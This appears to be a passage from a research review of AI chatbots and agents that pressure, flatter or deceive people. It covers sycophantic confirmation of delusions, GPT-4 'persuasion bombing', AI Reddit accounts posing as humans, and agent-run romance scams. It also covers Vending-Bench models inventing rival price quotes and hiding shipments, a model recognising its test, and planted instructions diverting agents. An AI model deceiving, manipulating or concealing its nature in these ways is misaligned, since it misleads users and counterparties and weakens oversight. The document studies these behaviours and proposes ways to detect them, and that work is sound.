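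Claude rarely seems to have pushed these users toward something they were resisting. Usually, a user looked for confirmation, received it, and built on it. Excessive agreement was much more common than outright invention. This differs from high-pressure persuasion, although a person who has heard for weeks that they have a divine mission may also stop listening to other advice.

Because of the privacy method, people outside Anthropic can't check the labels against the conversations, and the researchers noticed that the summaries weren't always accurate. They report that over 95% of the judge's ratings came within one level of a human rating. That is a loose standard on a four-level scale, since a judge that rated every conversation "mild" would meet it for all but the severe ones. If the judge wrongly rated one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, those mistakes would account for about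 two-thirds of the 0.076%. The initial filter also missed roughly a tenth of the relevant conversations, which would make the figure too low.

### How users rated these conversations

The researchers couldn't see whether users in the random sample liked what they read, so they also examined a set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. For all three kinds of risk, conversations with a moderate or severe risk received a higher share of thumbs-up than average.

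Ratings were also above average where users appeared to have adopted a false belief. Users who still hold a false belief can't mark the chatbot down for it. Ratings were well below average where users had acted on the chatbot's words against their own values. Many of these users had expressed regret, for example after sending an ex-partner a message that Claude had written.

The ratings apply to whole conversations, and people who give ratings may differ from those who don't. The ratings also don't show how the same user would have rated a more careful reply. They are still a warning for anyone who trains a chatbot on such ratings, as OpenAI did with the GPT-4o update that it withdrew. The share of rated conversations with a moderate or severe risk also rose during 2025, most sharply around June. *Who's in Charge?* does not establish the cause. New models may have contributed, as may changes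 in who gave feedback or in how much users were willing to reveal.

### Comparing selected and general samples

The three main rates come from very different samples:

| Source | How the researchers chose the conversations | What they counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Freitas and colleagues | Scripted goodbyes to five companion apps | Replies with a manipulative tactic | 37.4% |
| Moore and colleagues | Logs from 19 people who reported harm, all with signs of delusion | Chatbot messages giving grand significance | 37.5% |
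| *Who's in Charge?* | Random sample of a week's use of Claude | Conversations with a severe risk of distorted beliefs | 0.076% |

The rate in the harmed users' logs can't be meaningfully compared with the rate in the random sample, though it is nearly 500 times as high. One rate is per message and the other is per conversation. The criteria also differ, since praise for a business idea can count as grand significance, whereas a severe risk of distorted beliefs requires something like confirming a delusion. The chatbots were different too.

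The overall rate of grandiose claims can be low even if a few users receive them very often. Suppose that one user in 10,000 receives grandiose claims in 37.5% of messages, and everyone else in 0.1%. If all users exchange the same number of messages, the overall rate is 0.104%, barely above the 0.1% it would be without the severe cases. If the severely affected users exchange a hundred times as many messages as everyone else, the overall rate rises to about 0.47%, and these users receive nearly four-fifths of all grandiose claims.

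Anthropic's researchers looked at each conversation separately, so their results can't show whether the severe cases were spread across many people or concentrated among a few. To find out, a company would have to follow the same users over time. It could report the number of users who exceed some level of exposure in a month without publishing anyone's messages.

### Consultants who questioned GPT-4

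People can also come under pressure when they try to check a chatbot's work. *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users* (Walsh) describes a study of 72 Boston Consulting Group employees who used GPT-4 to decide which of a fictitious company's clothing brands deserved investment. The researchers, including Kate Kellogg and Steven Randazzo, logged 4,339 prompts and classified the rhetoric in the replies. *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* (Stackpole, 2026) gives the number of consultants as 244, perhaps because it includes those who didn't try to check the answers.

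The researchers call GPT-4's behaviour "persuasion bombing". When a consultant questioned a recommendation, GPT-4 first added statistics and other information to support it. If the consultant persisted, it apologised, flattered them and promised to be transparent, but kept the same conclusion. When questioned further, it used a wider mixture of arguments, claims of credibility and friendly "we" language. According to Walsh, the exchange came to resemble a sales pitch.

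This pattern differs from the sycophancy in the logs and the Claude conversations because GPT-4 agreed with the consultants in tone but did not change its recommendation. "You are correct in your assessment" sounds like a concession, so a consultant might not notice that the recommendation was the same. A judge could detect this by comparing the recommendation before and after each challenge, which is easier than deciding whether a particular apology is manipulative.

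Downes (2026) objects that the study tested a model from 2023. Its result therefore can't be assumed to hold for the models of late 2026. He also objects that the task may have no correct answer, and adds that language models imitate how people respond when asked to validate an answer. Defending a reasonable choice is not a fault, and someone who asks for a justification can expect one. Additional figures from GPT-4 are rational persuasion if they are accurate and relevant, and manipulation if it made them up.

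A fairer test would use questions with known answers and challenge the chatbot's right and wrong answers equally often. If it responded with the same statistics and reassurance in both cases, users couldn't tell from its confidence whether an answer was true. Kellogg and her colleagues recommend checking answers outside the chat, which is sensible whether or not the chatbot is manipulative.

### Which markers have appeared

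Guilt is the best-documented pressure marker in deployed chatbots. It appeared in about 8% of replies to goodbyes on the five companion apps, if the emotional neglect tactic counts as guilt. Grandiose stakes appeared in both the harmed users' logs and the random sample of Claude conversations, but no reliable rate exists for either. Chatbots also agreed that enemies were pursuing a user, which combines an appeal to fear with us-versus-them framing.

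The evidence on isolation is less direct. Claims of a unique connection made up 7.7% of chatbot messages in the harmed users' logs. Such a claim could make other people's advice seem less valuable, but it is much weaker than telling someone to ignore their sister. Flattery was very common, but the researchers did not code for demands that followed it, so they couldn't tell ordinary praise from the recruiter's praise followed by a request.

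These researchers did not count false dilemmas or false deadlines. "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" comes closest to false urgency, since it suggests a chance that will pass when the user leaves, but it sets no deadline and asks for no decision. Evidence of these tactics is probably lacking because researchers have looked at companion apps, whose makers want users to stay, and general assistants, which usually have nothing to sell.

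A broader catalogue comes from the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American digital-rights organisation. Joshi, Adjagbodjou and Luria (2026), in *Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots*, describe 37 patterns in five groups:

- collecting and keeping personal data without meaningful consent
- misleading people about what the chatbot is or can do
- prolonging conversations beyond what the user intended
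- creating a false emotional bond
- pushing people to pay, including pressured selling, teasers and claims about what other customers do

The report counts a pattern whether or not anyone designed it, because a language model can produce one that its developer didn't plan. It doesn't treat every pattern as equally harmful. Some users enjoy a chatbot that expresses affection, for example, so the report recommends leaving simulated emotion off unless the user turns it on.

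A report by Joshi and colleagues is mainly a review of earlier work on dark patterns, from which they selected those that could apply to chatbots. 404 Media's *New Study Reveals the Manipulative ‘Dark Patterns’ of AI Chatbots* presented it as research on how chatbots "prey on people's emotions". Joshi and colleagues illustrate the patterns with published cases and with prompts they tried themselves, and they warn that another attempt might produce a different reply. Their list includes pressured selling, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

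Researchers could get that figure by auditing shops' own chatbots the way the companion apps were audited, using a simulated customer who says they want to think it over.

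## Agents that persuade, sell and negotiate

A customer who tells a shop's chatbot that they want to think it over can close the window. If the shop uses an agent that can send emails and texts and look up the customer's records, the agent can try again the next day. Suppose a college gives an agent the goal of enrolling people on the data course:

- On Monday it emails a customer to ask what they hope to do with the course.
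- On Wednesday it texts them the story of a former student in a similar job.
- On Friday a second agent, writing for the admissions office, tells them it has held a place.
- On Sunday the first agent asks whether they still want the place, because the office needs to know.

An honest salesperson could send any one of these messages. Together, they give the customer a place they didn't ask for and then a reason to decide quickly. A detector that scored each message separately would probably flag none of them, and one that processed only the emails would miss Wednesday's text.

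### One comment in each thread

An agent can also spread its claims across many people, so that each person sees only a few. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich ran AI accounts on the Reddit forum ChangeMyView without telling its users. For each post, language models wrote sixteen replies, an LLM judge chose the best, and software published it after a random delay. The models tailored some replies to the poster's age, gender, ethnicity and politics, which another model had guessed from the poster's earlier posts. The researchers told the moderators only after the experiment had ended, and Reddit banned the accounts.

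*How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analysed 1,532 comments from 33 of these accounts, using Llama 3.3 70B to label how each comment used identity, authority, and agreement or disagreement.

| What the comment did | Share of comments |
|---|---|
| Disagreed with the user or challenged a premise | 93.3% |
| Cited an outside source, such as a law or a study | 74.8% |
| Conceded a point or partly agreed | 72.6% |
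| Claimed authority from personal experience | 64.7% |
| Referred to the user's identity | 46.1% |
| Claimed an identity for the writer | 42.9% |
| Claimed formal training or expertise | 3.9% |

The claims of identity matter most for detection. A language model has no profession, ethnicity or childhood, so when it posted as a veteran or a trauma counsellor, the claim was false. But a person could truthfully write the same sentence, so the wording alone doesn't show whether the claim is false.

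Some of the other figures are less informative. People post on this forum to hear counter-arguments, so frequent disagreement is unsurprising. The 46.1% is probably too high, because the published examples include passing mentions of "teenagers" and "American tourists" that had nothing to do with the user. Jaidka and Ahmed also conclude that the accounts appealed to authority much more than people do, since earlier research found no such appeal in most human counter-arguments on the forum. But the human comments came from other threads, so differences in subject could explain some of the gap.

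The labels didn't cover urgency, guilt or isolation, and the analysis can't show which tactics changed anyone's mind. It also treated every comment separately. Each account posted about 46 comments, almost all in different threads, so most users would have seen only one of them. Someone who read all 46 might notice that the writer claimed to be a nurse in one thread and a lawyer in another.

### Weeks of friendly messages

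In a romance-baiting scam, a stranger builds a friendship or romance by text over weeks or months and then persuades the victim to put money into a fake investment platform. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, interviewed five victims and 145 people who had worked in these operations. Many of the workers were victims of human trafficking, whom criminal groups had forced to run the conversations.

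The work has three stages. Junior workers contact large numbers of people and drop those who seem poor or sceptical. They build trust with the rest, then hand them over to senior staff, who bring in the money. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff worked only on the first two stages. The most obvious pressure comes in the third stage, when victims see small gains, face urgent demands to invest more, and have to pay invented fees if they try to withdraw their money.

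All 34 insiders interviewed from late 2024 onwards said workers used ChatGPT every day, mainly to translate, polish or draft messages. None described an operation that had fully automated the trust-building stage. They said trafficked labour still cost less than a model.

Gressel and colleagues tested whether an agent could do that work by asking volunteers to chat on WhatsApp with two partners for seven days. The volunteers didn't know that one partner was an agent, which was built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o and added typing delays and small mistakes. On the last day, each partner asked them to install a harmless app. Of the 22 people who finished, 46% installed the agent's app and 18% installed the human's. They also reported trusting the agent more.

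This is a difference of about six people, and the two partners recommended different apps for different reasons. The human partners were university staff with six hours of training, so they may have been much less persuasive than an experienced scammer. The experiment still shows that an agent could keep up a friendly false identity for a week. A few participants suspected it, but nearly all of them decided it was human after all.

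Gressel and colleagues then tested three content filters on 250 invented romance-baiting dialogues, which covered only the first two stages, and compared these dialogues with other scams and ordinary chats. The table shows the share of dialogues in which a filter flagged at least one message.

| Dialogues | Llama Guard 3 | OpenAI Moderation | Google Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax scams | 97.6% | 0% | 0% |
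| Overpayment scams | 75.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Romance-baiting | 2.0% | 18.8% | 1.6% |
| Ordinary chats | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% |

The researchers read the flagged romance-baiting messages and found that every flag was a mistake, so the filters had detected none of the scams. In one case, OpenAI's filter had classed an affectionate joke about someone's awkwardness as harassment.

OpenAI's and Google's filters had little chance of flagging these dialogues. The filters mainly detect toxic or harmful language, and the dialogues were friendly and ended before the scammer tried to extract money. A filter strict enough to flag them on their wording would also flag many conversations between real friends.

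The 18.8% shows another problem with checking long conversations one message at a time. Each dialogue had between 210 and 350 turns. If a filter wrongly flagged one turn in 1,350, and its errors were independent, it would flag about 19% of 280-turn dialogues. A rule that flags a whole conversation because of one message therefore produces more false alarms as conversations get longer.

Gressel and colleagues suggest looking instead at how a conversation develops, for example whether intimacy grows rapidly before the talk turns to money. They didn't test this. The method would also need a complete record of the conversation, which may not exist in one place. Scammers often move to an encrypted app, and if a worker pastes single messages into ChatGPT for translation, OpenAI sees only fragments. If a senior scammer handles the money without AI, the company that supplied the model may never see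 that stage.

An automated agent is easier to catch because someone has to give it instructions. In the experiment, the agent's prompt contained a false life story, an agenda for each day and an instruction not to reveal that it was an AI. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 followed that instruction every time the researchers asked whether they were AI. A company that supplies a model through its API can check the prompt for such instructions, even when every message the agent sends looks harmless.

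### Invented quotes

Commercial agents can mislead people without using a false identity. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* gives a model $500, a vending machine and a simulated year to make as much money as possible. Over 3,000 to 6,000 messages, the model finds suppliers, negotiates with them by email and restocks the machine. Under its instructions, only its final bank balance counts. Some simulated suppliers try to cheat the model.

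Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes how three recent models bargained. In one run, Claude Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a soda and asked its supplier to lower the price to $1.00, but the supplier refused. It then told another supplier that it was already paying $1.00, and that supplier matched the price. In another run, it cut the prices it had really paid by about 21% and presented the results as an old supplier's prices. It also claimed to have bought from that supplier for months, when it had done so for about three weeks.

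Grok 4.7 asked a wholesaler that was charging $2.55 to match a price of $2.45. Soon after, it falsely told a different supplier that its other wholesaler was already at $2.45. GPT-6 Sol also lied to suppliers, which Andon Labs had not seen a GPT model do before.

A false rival quote pressures a seller to lower the price or lose the order, but it looks like an ordinary, polite part of a negotiation. A judge could detect the lie by searching the model's inbox for the real price, but not by reading the email alone.

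Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's context window (the text it could draw on when writing) or if the model's reasoning shows that it made the figure up. This rule avoids counting a misremembered price as a lie. Lies and mistakes both misinform the supplier, so an auditor interested in the effect on suppliers should count both and report them separately.

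The examples suggest that a model can succeed without lying, though they don't show how often each model lied. GPT-6 Astra made the most money, averaging $15,515, and Andon Labs reports that it never lied. Opus 5.5 averaged $9,235. Among earlier Claude models, *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* found none of the deceptive tactics that Opus 4.8's recent predecessors had used, while *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* found that Claude Fable 5 had claimed to have a competing quote that didn't exist. A company therefore can't assume that a new version of a model will bargain as honestly as the last one.

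A model may also behave differently if it knows that the business isn't real. *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, reports that Claude Fable 5.2 recognised the benchmark and remembered details from the paper about it. The model treated a supplier's closure as a trick and suspected that the businesses it dealt with were fake. It might therefore treat real suppliers better or worse than its conduct in the simulation suggests.

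### Pressure between agents

When both sides use agents, one model may put pressure on another. *Profit is the Red Team (2026)* studied agents that tried to profit from each other, including in negotiations over a one-day rental of a computer chip. One group of tactics combined a very low first offer, a claim that another supplier was charging that price, and a need to decide the same day. Urgency was very rare in the donation conversations, but it fits bargaining better because real offers expire.

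High-pressure language may have little effect on another agent. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) tested 17 models as personal agents that bargain on a user's behalf. It measured how often they committed breaches, such as giving away private details the negotiation didn't require. In one set of conditions, the other side always made the same concessions and changed only its language. Urgent language raised the breach rate by only one percentage point, which could be due to chance, and appeals to authority made no difference. Instructions planted in the conversation, for example in text disguised as an automated compliance check, raised the rate by 16 points.

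*Magentic Marketplace* (2025) tested how buying agents respond when businesses put false endorsements, claims of popularity or warnings about competitors in their descriptions. The leading models mostly resisted these tactics. Some other models paid the manipulative businesses more, and planted instructions often diverted all of these models' payments. A detector that protects agents should therefore look for planted instructions as well as the persuasion tactics known to work on people.

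An agent can apply pressure through actions as well as messages. In *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), two agents negotiated over a slot, and in one condition the researchers told the first agent to use coercion. It could put a critical review on the permanent record of the person the other agent represented, or report the other agent for misconduct, which might get that agent suspended. A transcript of the negotiation alone could miss both actions, because the agent takes them through separate tools.

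The agents reached no deal in 44.7% of these coercive negotiations, and in 83% of those where Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the target. The coercing agent wasn't allowed to give way, and the researchers mistakenly stopped these negotiations after 8 turns instead of 12. The results therefore can't show whether coercion works better or worse than honest argument, or whether the targets would have given in later.

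### Checking an agent's history

*Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce (2026)* checks agents' emails in two stages. In the first, a judge looks for problems in the text, such as artificial urgency, guilt-tripping, or a claimed profit of $50 on sales of $20. The second checks facts about stock, balances, past transactions and identity. Only the second stage would catch an invented quote from a rival.

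The second stage needs different records for different claims. The examples here are invented.

| Claim in a message | Record that could check it |
|---|---|
| "Another supplier charges $2.45." | The agent's inbox and past orders |
| "Their offer expires tonight." | The rival's offer and its expiry date |
| "You already agreed to these terms." | Earlier emails between the two sides |
| "We've held a place for you." | The college's enrolment records |
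| "I worked as a nurse for ten years." | Whether a person or a program runs the account |

An agent's claims about what it was told can be easier to check than a person's, because its log can include everything it has read. A human buyer might have heard a price over the phone and kept no record of it. If an agent's log is complete and contains no supplier's quote of $2.45, the agent made up the quote or got it wrong. Wei and colleagues could similarly count what their prosecutor made up, because every trial came with a fixed list of evidence. *Evolving Deception (2026)* gives two competing agents private profiles of what they can do, and researchers can check the agents' bids to a client against those profiles.

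The detector also needs information about the agent's goal. A shopping assistant instructed to promote sponsored books can look like an enthusiastic bookseller to anyone who hasn't read its instructions. The goal also indicates which claims to check first. For example, an agent judged only on its bank balance has a reason to misstate prices to suppliers. A goal alone isn't evidence of pressure, since honest sales agents also have targets.

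A model produces between 60 and 100 million tokens, or pieces of words, during one Vending-Bench run, so reading everything takes a lot of computing. Reading summaries would take less, but they could easily leave out the $1.35 that exposes a false claim of $1.00. A more practical detector could extract every price, deadline and rival offer the agent mentions and search the original records for each one. It should also read the agent's notes, which the agent can use to repeat a tactic from one exchange to the next. Grok 4.7 wrote in its notes that it should hide duplicate shipments from suppliers.

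To assess pressure on one customer, the detector would have to arrange all the messages that customer received in order, including texts and messages from other agents. It could then detect that the admissions office "held" a place nobody had requested, and that the deadline came from the same company two days later. The customer can't see those records, but can ask who requested the place and what will happen to it if they wait a week.
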